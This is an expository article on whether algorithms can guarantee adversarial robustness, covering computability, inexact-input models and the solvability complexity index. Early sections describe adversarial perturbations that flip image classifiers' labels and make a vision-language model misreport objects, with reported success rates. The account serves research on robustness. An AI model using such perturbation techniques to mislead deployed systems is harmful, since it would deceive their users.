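# Can algorithms guarantee adversarial robustness? Computability barriers and the solvability complexity index

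## Adversarial examples and what a guarantee could mean

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to each input, such as the name of a digit to a scanned character or the name of an animal to a photograph. Most image classifiers today are neural networks. Researchers have studied for more than a decade how a change to the input that is too small for a person to notice can make these networks give a wrong label. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation if it stays below a stated size. Mathematicians, including a group around Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge, have asked whether an algorithm could ever guarantee that a classifier resists these changes, and have proved that in some cases no algorithm can.

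*A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, describes a typical case. It starts with a photograph of a peacock that SqueezeNet, an 18-layer network trained on over a million images in 1,000 categories, labels correctly. An attack algorithm with access to the network's internals then adjusted the pixels until the network labelled the image "scorpion". The two photographs look identical. The same procedure also produced the false labels "Rottweiler" and "toaster". According to the survey, such attacks work on almost any image in experiments, and these images were not chosen for being easy to attack.

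### Networks, training and margins

Most of the theorems concern ReLU networks, which alternate two simple operations. An affine map multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The function ρ(x) = max(0, x), the "rectified linear unit", then replaces every negative entry with zero. A network with L layers is the composition

φ = W^L ρ W^(L−1) ρ … ρ W^1,

where each W is an affine map. The result is piecewise linear: flat facets that meet at creases. The number of layers and the number of neurons in each layer make up the architecture, and a designer who settles both before seeing the data has fixed the architecture.

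Training data are inputs whose labels are already known. A cost function measures the mismatch between the network's outputs and those labels as a single number, and training searches for matrix entries that make this number small. The first theorem in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2025) requires of the cost function only that it is zero exactly when outputs and labels agree. Standard training therefore rewards a network for its behaviour at the training points but does not directly penalise errors at nearby inputs.

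To say how far away is far enough, suppose the network computes a score F_s(x) for each class s, and that the label of x is the class r with the highest score. The classifier is robust (Hansen's papers say "stable") at x with radius ε if every z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε receives the same label r. The norm is a choice. The most common one in this literature is ‖·‖∞, the largest change to any single pixel. The margin at x is

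m(x) = F_r(x) − max over s ≠ r of F_s(x),

the lead of the winning class over the runner-up. Leaving ties aside, robustness at radius ε means that class r keeps a positive lead at every point of the ball around x, and the robustness radius of x is the largest ε for which it does.

An image can have a large margin but a small robustness radius. In a linear classifier with two classes, the difference between the scores is w·x + b. Changing every pixel by ε in the worst direction lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the |w_i|, so the robustness radius is m(x)/‖w‖₁. For an image of 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, weights of size 0.01 each, and a margin of 1, ‖w‖₁ is 100. The label therefore flips once every pixel has moved by 0.01 in the worst direction, or about two and a half of the 255 grey levels. Random changes of the same size would typically move the score difference by only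 0.01, a hundredth of the margin. Random noise is therefore a poor test of robustness, as Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin also point out for networks in general. In a ReLU network, the weights w differ from facet to facet, so the formula holds only as far as the nearest crease, and a guarantee has to cover every facet that the ball touches.

Robustness is also not useful without accuracy, because a classifier that gives every picture the same label is robust everywhere. A classifier that uses two labels cannot be robust at every input, because it has to switch between them somewhere. Bastounis and colleagues therefore test networks only on sets of points that lie at least 2δ apart and whose true label stays constant within distance δ, where it is reasonable to require both robustness and accuracy.

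Current models do not meet it. Adversarial training, which shows a network perturbed images while it learns, has helped a good deal but has not removed the problem. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared four leading classifiers trained this way on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The best of them, Swin-L, labels 79.7% of a 1,000-image sample correctly. Its accuracy falls to 62.3% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, when each pixel may change by at most 4/255. On the smaller images of CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, the accuracy of the most robust model in the catalogue analysed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) falls from 93.6% to 75.28%. Both lower figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on some of the images where these attacks failed.

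Newer systems that answer questions about pictures have the same weakness. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) attacked the vision-language model Qwen3-VL with changes of at most 4/255 per pixel. In 38% of image pairs, the model named the attackers' chosen object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original object was. The attackers had full access to the model, and their perturbations did not have to survive compression or work on other models. The figure therefore measures the model's fragility more than the danger from a practical attack.

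### Four questions behind one word

Regulators and customers would like something firmer than a record of failed attacks. The European Union's AI Act, for example, calls for high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit their vulnerabilities. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin argue that generically worded, unquantified rules of this kind have to reckon with the impossibility results. But even after a rule names a norm and a radius, "guarantee" can refer to any of four things:

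- Existence: is there a network that is both accurate and robust on the task?
- Computation: can an algorithm produce such a network from the data?
- Verification: can an algorithm decide whether a given network is robust?
- Execution: does the answer hold for the program that actually runs, with its rounded numbers?

The existence question is often the easiest to answer. Under the Universal Approximation Theorem, neural networks with any continuous non-polynomial activation function, including ReLU, can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy. Bastounis and colleagues point out that the theorem gives little insight into how, or whether, such networks can be computed.

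A toy example is enough to distinguish all four. Let the inputs be single numbers and let the network be φ(z) = max(0, z − t), with one adjustable number t. The classifier gives label 1 when φ(z) is positive and label 0 otherwise. Only the input 0 matters, and the radius is 1/3, so the label must not change anywhere between −1/3 and 1/3. This happens only if t ≥ 1/3, which gives label 0 on the whole interval, or t < −1/3, which gives label 1. An accurate and robust network therefore exists whichever label is correct, for example with t = 1 if the correct label is 0 and t = −1 if it is 1.

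Now let the right label depend on a measured quantity a. It is 1 if a is positive and 0 if not. The algorithm may request a to as many decimals as it likes but never receives it exactly. Suppose that a is 0 and that every request returns 0. Sooner or later the algorithm has to stop and choose a network with label 0. Say it has requested at most k decimals by then. It could have received exactly the same replies if a had been 10^−(k+1), where the right label is 1, and it would have made the same choice. So a good network exists for every a, and no algorithm finds it for every a. (The example cheats a little, since training data normally arrive with their labels attached. Bastounis and colleagues prove a theorem of the same general shape for the training of ReLU networks.)

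Without that difficulty, when everyone knows that the right label is 0, producing a robust network is trivial, since setting t = 1 is enough. Checking someone else's network can be harder. Suppose its t is available only through measurements and happens to equal 1/3. The network is robust, but every finite reading of t also fits a value slightly below 1/3, for which the network is not robust. No algorithm can therefore decide correctly for all t. Certifying robustness is easier than deciding it, because a certifier may abstain. For example, an algorithm that reads t to within 0.0001, declares the network robust if the reading exceeds 0.3335, and otherwise abstains will never make a false declaration.

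Finally, let t be exactly 1/3, written as a fraction. Verification is now a single comparison, and the answer is yes. But a program that stores t in the common 16-bit format uses 1365/4096, about 0.33325, because no finite binary fraction equals 1/3. Given the input 0.3333 in higher precision, that program computes a slightly positive φ and returns the label 1, even though the input is in the interval where we proved the label to be 0. The proof is correct for the function with t = 1/3, but the program computes a different function because it uses the rounded t.

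### Three kinds of "no"

A negative answer can also mean more than one thing. In *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019) discussed an early form of the theorem on fixed architectures and wrote of its robust network that "there is no known way to construct this network". This describes the state of knowledge, which one good idea could change. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) lists several "worlds" we might inhabit, including one in which robust classifiers exist, run efficiently, and can be learned efficiently from few examples. If image recognition belongs to that world, the failures so far show only that nobody has found the method.

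A stronger claim is that no fast method exists. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) shows that for some tasks, a modest amount of data contains enough information to identify a robust classifier, but finding one is intractable for a broad class of algorithms, those that learn about the data only through statistical queries. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) shows that the difficulty can also lie in running a robust classifier rather than learning one, because some tasks have both efficient and robust classifiers but none that is both. In both cases, someone with unlimited time could still find and use a robust classifier.

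"No method at all" means that even unlimited time would not help. The standard example is Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether a polynomial with integer coefficients has a root in whole numbers. A computer can try candidates one after another and will eventually find a root if there is one. If there is none, the search never ends, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide every case. For any single equation, a correct algorithm does exist, namely the one that prints the right answer, and the same is true for any single value of a in the toy example. Impossibility theorems of this kind apply to one procedure that has to work for a whole family of problems. They do not imply that a particular network must resist analysis.

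In a talk abstract, Alexander Bastounis lists the attempts to make deep learning robust alongside alchemy and Hilbert's wish for an algorithm, and holds that such repeated failures typically come from barriers in the method. That inference seems too quick, because one would expect a long run of failures under all three readings of "no", and only a proof can establish which one applies to robust deep learning. But the theorem of Bastounis and colleagues on fixed architectures rules out only one way of working, and they say that a change of methodology could still resolve the instability.

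### Smale's 18th problem

Hansen's group places this work under a much larger question, the last of the 18 problems that the mathematician Stephen Smale listed for the 21st century: "What are the limits of intelligence, both artificial and human?" Smale compiled the list at Vladimir Arnold's request and modeled it on Hilbert's.

Adversarial perturbations bear on that question because they fool the machine but not a person doing the same task. Thesing and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. Someone learns the foreign word for "fire truck" from pictures in which every fire truck happens to have a small blue line. The learner may conclude that the word means "blue line", and will then score perfectly on any test where the line is present and fail when it is missing. Thesing and colleagues conjecture that deep learning regularly picks up such "false structures", which correlate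 with the right label but break under tiny changes. They add that people have limits too, since the network may also be using real information that people cannot see. They concede that standard mathematics alone can never prove the conjecture. Bastounis and colleagues sharpen the comparison by showing that, on the problems in their theorem, another network is both accurate and robust, so the fault lies in the method rather than the task.

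The link is somewhat ambitious. An abstract for a talk by Hansen at the University of Oslo compares today's optimism about AI with Hilbert's optimism about mathematics, which Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing overturned by proving that some statements cannot be proved and some problems cannot be solved by any algorithm. It predicts a similar outcome for deep learning. Smale was sceptical of arguments from Gödel's theorem to the limits of intelligence, and he wanted a mathematical model of intelligence, which theorems about ReLU networks do not supply. The technical connection is more solid. Smale wrote that algorithms which work only in exact arithmetic "can offer only limited understanding", and he called for models of computation that accept approximate inputs and allow for rounding. Bastounis and colleagues use such a model for their non-computability theorem. In the toy example, one comparison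 decides whether the network is robust if t is known exactly, but no algorithm can decide this if t is known only to finite precision, however high.

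## What an algorithm can do with real numbers

The definition of an algorithm depends on the model of computation, and the choice of model matters most when the data are real numbers. A Turing machine works on finite strings of symbols. A Blum–Shub–Smale (BSS) machine stores real numbers exactly and compares them in one step. In the inexact-input model, either machine receives only approximations of its data. The practical meaning of the non-computability theorems depends on whether the inexact-input model fairly represents computation in practice.

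### Turing machines and the halting problem

*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) models a person calculating with pencil and squared paper as a machine. The machine has finitely many internal states and a tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. It scans one square at a time. Its current state and the scanned symbol determine its next move, in which it may write or erase a symbol, step one square left or right, and change its state. A machine with four states can print 010101… forever, and it thereby computes 1/3, which is 0.010101… in binary. A number is computable if some machine prints its digits one after another without end. π, e and every real root of a polynomial with integer coefficients are computable.

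Most real numbers are not computable. A finite table of instructions describes each Turing machine, and Turing showed how to encode that table as a whole number. One can therefore list all the machines, and with them all the computable numbers, but no list contains every real number.

Turing allowed only finitely many symbols because an infinite supply would include symbols "differing to an arbitrarily small extent", which nobody could tell apart. He thought this restriction had little effect, since a string of symbols can replace a single one. A finite string is enough for any whole number or fraction, but a typical real number needs an infinite string, and a machine that stops has read only a finite part of it.

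Because a table of instructions is itself a number, one program can take another as its input. The halting problem is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a program H could do this. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when its input is its own text. D then runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, it therefore stops if H outputs that it runs forever, and runs forever if H outputs that it stops. H is wrong either way, so no program can solve the halting problem.

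This is a later restatement of Turing's argument, which concerns machines that print digits for ever. He supposed that some method could pick these out from the list of all machines, and used it to build a machine whose nth digit is the nth digit of the nth machine picked out. When the new machine reaches its own entry in the list, it has to copy a digit that it has not yet computed, so it never gets any further. Turing derived from this that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a 0. Running a program can confirm that it stops but not that it runs for ever, just as a search can confirm that a polynomial has whole-number roots but not that it has none.

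### Machines that store real numbers exactly

Numerical analysts usually describe their algorithms as operations on real numbers. Newton's method for solving f(x) = 0, for example, replaces x with x − f(x)/f′(x), and they count this as a few operations, however many digits the numbers have. Blum, Shub and Smale made this convention into a formal model of computation in *On a Theory of Computation and Complexity over the Real Numbers* (1989). In *Computing over the Reals*, Blum later called the Turing model's dependence on 0s and 1s "fundamentally inadequate" as a foundation for modern scientific computing.

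A BSS machine is a flow chart. An input node loads a list of real numbers. A computation node applies a polynomial, or a quotient of polynomials, to the stored numbers. A branch node evaluates a polynomial h and follows one arrow if h(x) < 0 and the other if h(x) ≥ 0. An output node ends the run. Each visit to a node takes one step. Over the integers, BSS machines compute exactly the functions that Turing machines compute.

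Working with real numbers adds exact branching to what an algorithm can do. To decide whether x = 0, the algorithm can branch once on whether h(x) = −x² is negative, which it is for every x except 0. The branch node in effect reads infinitely many digits at once, so it can distinguish 0 from 10^(−1000) even though their first 999 decimals are the same.

An example from Blum and colleagues shows how powerful this makes the machine. For any set S of positive whole numbers, the machine can have a built-in constant s whose nth binary digit is 1 if n belongs to S and 0 if not. To find the nth digit, the machine doubles s, compares the result with 1, subtracts 1 if the result is at least 1, and repeats this n times. If S is the set of code numbers of all programs that stop, the machine solves the halting problem. The definition allows such a constant, although nobody could ever supply it.

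Even BSS machines cannot decide some questions, such as whether a point belongs to the Cantor set. This set is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after one removes the middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on without end. A BSS machine can confirm that a point lies outside the set by checking the removed gaps one by one, but no BSS machine can confirm membership for every point inside. The inputs on which a BSS machine stops always form a countable union of sets, each defined by finitely many polynomial inequalities and therefore made up of finitely many connected pieces. Every connected piece of the Cantor set is a single point, so if such a union equaled the Cantor set, each set in it would be finite. The union would then be countable, but the Cantor set is uncountable.

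Some functions, such as the square root, are computable in the Turing model but not in the BSS model. Along any path through a BSS machine's flow chart, the output is a quotient of polynomials in the input. The square root is not such a quotient on any interval, so no BSS machine returns √x exactly for every positive x. A Turing machine that reads the digits of x can compute √x to any number of digits.

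### Inputs known only to finite precision

Smale (1998), in *Mathematical Problems for the Next Century*, used exact real-number machines to state several of his problems, including the ninth, on linear programming. For his version of P versus NP over the complex numbers, he wrote that the traditional definition of a Turing machine "makes no sense". Later in the list, he called for models that go beyond his own machine by including approximate inputs and rounding. He had already answered no to the title question of a panel discussion, the AMS-SIAM Summer Seminar's *Does Numerical Analysis Need a Model of Computation?* (1995), so he did not mean that practitioners had to wait for these models. He said in the discussion that specialists in differential equations had done good work without the modern theory of dynamical systems, although that theory brought much insight.

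One way to answer the call is to build rounding into the BSS theory, as *A Theory of Complexity, Condition and Roundoff* (2014) does. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Extended Smale's 9th Problem*, instead keep the machine and restrict its access to the data. The algorithm never receives the input ι, which is a list of real numbers. It may name any whole number k, and an oracle then returns a list O(ι, k) with

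‖O(ι, k) − ι‖∞ ≤ 2^(−k),

so that every entry is within 2^(−k) of the true one. The algorithm chooses k as it runs, in the light of earlier replies, and may make as many requests as it likes before it stops. Where speed matters, a request for precision k takes a time polynomial in k. The group calls this the extended model but does not claim to have invented it, and cites Errett Bishop, Ker-I Ko and László Lovász among those who used it before.

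The definition also requires the algorithm to succeed whichever valid oracle it gets. Otherwise, the errors in the oracle's replies could reveal the answer. For example, an oracle could return exactly 0 if x = 0 and otherwise a non-zero number within the permitted distance of x. Its replies would satisfy the inequality, and an algorithm written for this oracle could decide whether x = 0 after one request. Real measurement errors don't encode the answer this way, so a method that relied on them to do so should not count as an algorithm.

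No algorithm can decide for every real number x whether x = 0 if it must work with every valid oracle, for the same reason that no algorithm could choose the right label in the toy example. Suppose one could. When x = 0 and the oracle always returns 0, the algorithm must stop and answer "yes" after requests up to some precision k. If x is 2^(−(k+1)) instead, a valid oracle may still return 0 up to precision k and x itself beyond that. This is allowed because 0 differs from x by less than the error permitted at each precision up to k. The algorithm receives the same replies, so it again answers "yes", although x is not 0.

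The argument holds whatever the algorithm does between requests. A BSS machine can compare the replies exactly, but this doesn't help, because the replies are the same in both runs. The argument even covers the "general algorithms" of Hansen's group, which can perform any operation on finitely many pieces of the input. The impossibility here comes from missing information, whereas the halting problem is unsolvable even for programs that are given their complete input.

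A Turing machine cannot in general decide whether x = 0, even when it is given the text of a program that generates x and so determines it completely. For any program P, let x be 2^(−n) if P stops at its nth step and 0 if it never stops. A program can approximate x with error less than 2^(−k) by running P for k steps, then returning 2^(−n) if P has stopped at step n and 0 if it is still running. But x = 0 exactly when P never stops, so a method that could decide from the text of such programs whether x = 0 would solve the halting problem.

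As with halting, the failure is one-sided. If x is not 0, an algorithm can confirm this by requesting higher and higher precision until a reply exceeds its error bound in size. The difficulty disappears if there is a gap between 0 and the other possible inputs. For example, if x is known to be either 0 or at least 10^(−6) in size, one request with k = 21 is enough, because replies for x = 0 are then below 0.0000005 in size and all others are above it.

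### Why computable functions are continuous

The argument about x = 0 extends to any function f whose value an algorithm can compute to every desired accuracy. Suppose the input is x, the desired accuracy is 2^(−n), and the oracle is twice as accurate as it has to be, so that its reply to a request for precision j is within 2^(−(j+1)) of x. The algorithm stops after requests up to some precision k and returns a number q. The same replies are valid for any x′ within 2^(−(k+1)) of x, since their distance from x′ is at most 2^(−(j+1)) + 2^(−(k+1)) ≤ 2^(−j) when j ≤ k. Given these replies, the algorithm returns q for x′ as well. Both f(x) and f(x′) are therefore within 2^(−n) of q, so they differ by at most 2·2^(−n). Since n was arbitrary, f is continuous at x.

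*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) applies the same principle to inputs that are computable numbers. Its simplest example is the sign function, which is −1 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones. Allowing a small error does not help, because no computable function approximates the sign function on the whole line to within any fixed error smaller than 1. A smooth substitute such as (2/π)·arctan(x) is accurate away from 0, and a steeper one is accurate closer to 0, but each fails on some interval around 0.

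A classifier has the same problem, because its labels jump. On a connected set of inputs, such as all images with real-valued pixels between 0 and 1, a continuous function that takes only the values 1, 2, 3 and so on has to be constant. Boche and colleagues conclude that an algorithm can compute a classifier with at least two labels only if gaps separate the classes. If one class fills the interval from 0 to 1 and the other the interval from 2 to 3, an algorithm can find the right label by comparing a good approximation of the input with 1.5. If the classes come arbitrarily close to each other, no algorithm gives the right label for every input. This limits machine learning less than it may seem, because the scores of a ReLU network are continuous, and an algorithm can compute them if it can approximate the weights. The margin is continuous too, so an algorithm can confirm that it is positive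 whenever it is, and runs forever only when there is an exact tie.

Continuity is necessary for computability but not sufficient. For example, the constant function whose value is s, the number that encodes the halting problem, is continuous, but no Turing machine computes it.

The lesson also applies only where each input has a single correct answer. Suppose that x lies between 0 and 1 and that the algorithm may answer either "x is below 0.1" or "x is above 0", as long as the answer is true. It can request x to within 1/32, give the first answer if the reply is below 0.05, and give the second otherwise. For x = 0.05, the algorithm's choice depends on the oracle's reply, but either answer is true. Training a network is a problem of this kind, since many networks are usually acceptable. To prove that no algorithm can train one, we therefore have to find inputs that are arbitrarily close together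 but share no acceptable answer, because a jump alone does not rule out an algorithm.

### The floating-point objection

All this can seem remote from actual machine learning, which uses numbers of finite precision. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels consists of 784 whole numbers between 0 and 255, and a stored weight is a binary fraction of limited length. A computer can compare two such numbers exactly in one instruction. There are finitely many such images, about 10^1888, so a finite table could in principle hold the right answer for each. Traub, a computer scientist at Columbia University, pointed out that the computer is a finite-state machine and that the universe does not contain the infinitely many bits that a single real number needs. Boche and colleagues prove that replacing the continuum with a fixed grid of values removes the computability barriers in classification and training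 or makes them at least partly avoidable.

Bastounis and colleagues reply that the stored strings only approximate the numbers they stand for, as with 1/3 in the toy example. Many medical imaging problems use matrices from the discrete cosine transform. Their entries are often irrational, so no finite string represents them exactly in any base. Each operation on the stored numbers also introduces further rounding.

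The sum 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3, which equals 0, shows both effects. The usual 64-bit format cannot represent any of the three numbers exactly, and the exact result for the stored versions is 2^(−55). The computer returns 2^(−54) because it also rounds the sum of the first two numbers. A program that tests whether the result equals 0 therefore answers "no", which is correct for the number in its memory but wrong for the original sum.

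Numerical analysts have a standard way to treat the second kind of rounding as if it were the first. Barring overflow, a computed sum of x and y equals (x + y)(1 + δ), where |δ| ≤ 2^(−53). This is the exact sum of x(1 + δ) and y(1 + δ), so the computer has found the exact answer for slightly different inputs. Backward error analysis extends this reasoning to longer calculations, and Bastounis and colleagues use it to justify inexact input as a realistic model. They claim this only for "certain cases", since not every calculation can be treated this way.

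The reply is convincing when the right answer depends on a physical quantity or a mathematical formula behind the data. Moving to a grid does not avoid the problem in that case, because the map from real numbers to grid values is itself non-computable, as Boche and colleagues prove. Rounding to the nearest whole number jumps at 0.5, so an algorithm given only approximations of a brightness cannot always determine the correct grey level. A camera outputs a level anyway, which is harmless as long as both neighbouring levels lead to an acceptable answer.

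The reply is much weaker for a trained network, because the weights in the file define the network and don't approximate some truer weights. Whether the network is robust is therefore a question about exact numbers. Rounding errors arise only when a computer evaluates the network's function, which is a problem for certifiers but no reason to treat the weights as unknown.

The oracle in this model supplies any number of digits of an input, while a real sensor has limited precision. If an algorithm fails on a set of real-valued inputs even with this extra precision, it cannot succeed on the same set with 8 bits per pixel. But an impossibility theorem for a broad set of inputs need not hold for a narrower one. The numerical analyst Arieh Iserles raised a similar objection at the 1995 AMS-SIAM Summer Seminar. He said that formal models treat general problems, such as all systems of n linear equations,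 while the systems people solve in practice have special structure, and solving them well depends on exploiting it.

In the inexact-input model, the proof that no algorithm can always decide whether x = 0 relies on inputs closer to 0 than any precision fixed in advance. The smallest positive number in the 64-bit floating-point format is 2^(−1074). If every input is known to be exactly a number in this format, an algorithm that requests x to within 2^(−1076) always decides correctly, even though it still receives only approximations. Applying such a theorem to real software therefore also requires knowing at what precision the failures begin, since an error in the first decimal could change the label while one in the thousandth binary digit would hardly matter.

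## The solvability complexity index

No algorithm can always decide whether x = 0 if it can read x only to finite precision. An algorithm can, however, start with the guess that x = 0, read x to higher and higher precision, and switch to "not 0" once a reading rules 0 out. The guess changes at most once, so it is right from some point on, but if x is 0, no finite number of readings can confirm it. The solvability complexity index (SCI) is the smallest number of successive limits of this kind needed to solve a problem. It is 0 if an algorithm can stop with the right answer and 1 if the best an algorithm can do is produce guesses that converge to the right answer. It is 2 or more if no algorithm produces guesses that converge to the right answer for every input, so that the solution requires nested limits.

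### The four parts of a problem

Ben-Artzi, Hansen and colleagues (2015), in *Can Everything Be Computed?*, specify a computational problem by four things:

- a set Ω of inputs,
- a space M of possible answers, with a distance between any two of them,
- a target function Ξ, which assigns the right answer to each input,
- a set Λ of functions on Ω, each of which returns one number that the algorithm may read.

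For an infinite system of linear equations Ax = b, for example, Ω contains the pairs (A, b) in which the infinite matrix A is invertible, M is a space of vectors, and Ξ(A, b) is the solution A^(−1)b. Each function in Λ returns a single entry of A or b, so an algorithm can read any finite number of entries but never all of them. The distance on M defines what it means for approximate answers to converge. For a yes-or-no question, "yes" and "no" are at distance 1, so a sequence of answers converges only if it eventually stops changing.

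*Foundational Analysis of the Solvability Complexity Index* (Sorg, 2026) shows that if two inputs have different right answers but agree on all the information in Λ, no algorithm can tell them apart, however many limits it uses, so the SCI is infinite. Some problems, such as training a network, have many acceptable answers. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) allows for this by letting Ξ take several values at once.

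### General algorithms

A general algorithm Γ gives an answer Γ(A) for each input A after reading finitely many pieces of information about A. If another input B agrees with A on every piece that Γ reads from A, then Γ must read the same pieces from B and give the same answer. Γ can therefore choose what to read next based only on what it has already read. The definition doesn't limit what Γ does with the pieces, so Γ may even apply a function to them that no Turing machine can compute.

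A Turing machine or BSS machine that always stops is a general algorithm, because in finitely many steps it can read only finitely many pieces of the input. (In the inexact-input model, these pieces are the oracle's replies rather than the numbers themselves.) If no general algorithm solves a problem, then neither kind of machine does, and neither will any future machine that must answer after reading finitely many pieces. But a problem that a general algorithm solves may still be unsolvable by these machines, since a general algorithm may be impossible to run. A lower bound is therefore most informative when it holds for general algorithms, and a positive result is most informative when it uses only operations that a computer can carry out.

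The proof that no algorithm can always decide whether x = 0 gives a lower bound for general algorithms. The same argument shows that no algorithm can always decide whether an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s contains a 1, if it reads the sequence one entry at a time. An algorithm that answers "no" on the sequence 000… has read only finitely many entries, so it also answers "no", incorrectly, on a sequence whose only 1 is among the entries it did not read.

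### Towers and classes

A tower of height 1 is a sequence of general algorithms Γ_1, Γ_2, … whose outputs converge to Ξ(A) for every input A. In a tower of height 2, each algorithm has two indices, and

Ξ(A) = lim_(n₂→∞) lim_(n₁→∞) Γ_(n₂,n₁)(A).

Taller towers have more indices, and a tower of height 0 is a single algorithm that returns Ξ(A) exactly. The SCI of a problem is the smallest height of a tower that solves it, or infinity if no tower does. The SCI also depends on which operations the algorithms may use. Colbrook and Hansen's *The foundations of spectral computations via the Solvability Complexity Index hierarchy* (2019) distinguishes general towers, which do not restrict these operations, from arithmetic towers.

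The order of the limits matters. One first lets n₁ grow for each fixed n₂, and then lets n₂ grow. Usually, no algorithm can compute the inner limits. If the definition required them to be general algorithms, they would form a sequence that converges to the answer, and as Sorg points out, every finite height above 1 would reduce to 1.

The classes of the SCI hierarchy record the number of limits and also whether the error is under control. In the indexing that Bastounis and colleagues use:

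- Δ_0 contains the problems that an algorithm solves exactly in finite time.
- Δ_1 contains those with a sequence of algorithms Γ_n whose error is at most 2^(−n).
- Δ_2 contains those that one limit solves, with or without a bound on the error.
- Δ_(m+1), for m ≥ 1, contains those that m limits solve.

The subscript is one higher than the number of limits, so a problem in Δ_3 has an SCI of at most 2. Computing a square root to any number of digits is a typical problem in Δ_1. For yes-or-no questions, Δ_1 is the same as Δ_0, because an answer with an error of at most 1/2 must be correct.

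If the answers have an order, a problem belongs to Σ_1 if some sequence of algorithms converges to Ξ(A) from below, and to Π_1 if some sequence converges from above. Let 0 stand for "no" and 1 for "yes". In a Σ_1 problem, the outputs never exceed the true value, so an output of 1 settles the answer, while a 0 may still change. An algorithm can therefore confirm every "yes" in finite time but may never be able to confirm a "no". In the inexact-input model, "Is x different from 0?" is a Σ_1 question and "Is x equal to 0?" is a Π_1 question. If a question belongs to both classes, running the two procedures side by side decides it.

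Σ_m and Π_m are defined in the same way for m limits, with the outermost limit approaching from below for Σ_m and from above for Π_m. Bastounis and colleagues consider Σ_1 and Π_1 crucial for computer-assisted proofs because algorithms in these classes never make a false final claim, even when the problem cannot be fully decided. If robustness were in Σ_1, some certifier would confirm every robust classifier, given enough time.

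### Three questions about programs

Some questions about a computer program p show how the classification works. Here the algorithms are Turing machines that receive the text of p.

"Does p stop within 1,000 steps?" has SCI 0. One runs p for 1,000 steps and looks.

The halting problem is to decide whether a program p ever stops. Let Γ_n(p) be 1 if p stops within n steps and 0 otherwise. If p stops at step 7,000, the outputs are 0 up to n = 6,999 and 1 from then on. If p never stops, they are always 0. In both cases the limit is correct and no output exceeds it, so the problem is in Σ_1. Turing's theorem rules out an SCI of 0, so the SCI is 1.

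Deciding whether p stops on infinitely many of the inputs 1, 2, 3, … requires two limits. Let Γ_(n₂,n₁)(p) be 1 if p stops within n₁ steps on at least n₂ of the inputs from 1 to n₁, and 0 otherwise. For n₂ = 5, the output changes from 0 to 1 once n₁ is large enough to include five inputs on which p stops within n₁ steps, and stays at 0 if p stops on fewer than five inputs. The inner limit is therefore 1 exactly when p stops on at least n₂ inputs. As n₂ grows, this value stays at 1 if p stops on infinitely many inputs, and otherwise drops to 0 and stays there. These values approach the outer limit from above, so the problem is in Π_2.

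One limit is not enough. Suppose a program G took p and n, and its outputs G(p, n) converged to the right answer as n grows. A theorem of Stephen Kleene lets us write programs that use their own text. Let q be the program that, on input x, searches for a number n ≥ x with G(q, n) = 0 and stops when it finds one. If the outputs G(q, n) converge to 1, only finitely many of them are 0, so q stops on only finitely many inputs and the right answer is 0. If they converge to 0, q stops on every input and the right answer is 1. G is wrong about q in both cases, so the SCI is 2.

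The second limit affects what someone running the tower can conclude from its output. An output of 1 at n₂ = 5 proves that p stops on at least five inputs, but this is little evidence that it stops on infinitely many. An output of 0 may mean only that n₁ was too small. No computable rule for choosing n₁ from n₂ can fix this for every program, because it would reduce the two limits to one.

The index can take any value. For every l ≥ 2, Bastounis and colleagues construct a yes-or-no problem about whole numbers with SCI exactly l, and a single problem that contains all of these has an infinite SCI. They start from definitions such as "the least n for which this polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers", which refer to nothing if every n has a solution. They conclude that an AI system that translates mathematical prose into a formal proof language, and always recognises when a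 definition is empty, would have to solve a problem with an infinite SCI. When they call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem", they mean harder than any problem with a finite SCI, and the claim applies only to a translator that never abstains.

### How the permitted information changes the index

The input is again an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, and the problem is to decide whether it contains infinitely many 1s. Two limits are enough, using algorithms Γ_(n₂,n₁) that output "yes" if at least n₂ of the first n₁ entries are 1s. One limit is not enough for algorithms that may only read single entries, whatever operations they perform.

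The proof constructs a sequence that defeats a given tower of height 1. It starts with 000…, which contains no 1s. The outputs have to converge to "no", so some algorithm in the tower outputs "no" after reading finitely many entries. The proof keeps all entries up to the last one read, puts a 1 after them, and fills the rest with 0s. The new sequence contains a single 1, so a later algorithm in the tower also outputs "no" after reading finitely many entries. The proof keeps those, adds another 1, and repeats the process indefinitely. The final sequence contains infinitely many 1s, but infinitely many algorithms in the tower output "no" on it.

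Now let the algorithm read the sequence as one real number, the decimal x = 0.a₁a₂a₃…, whose digits are all 0 or 1. The input and the question remain the same, but the SCI can change:

| What the algorithm may read and do | Does a 1 occur? | Do infinitely many 1s occur? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single entries, any operations | 1 | 2 |
| x to any finite precision, any operations | 1 | 2 |
| x exactly, operations of a BSS machine | 0 | 1 |
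| x exactly, any operations | 0 | 0 |

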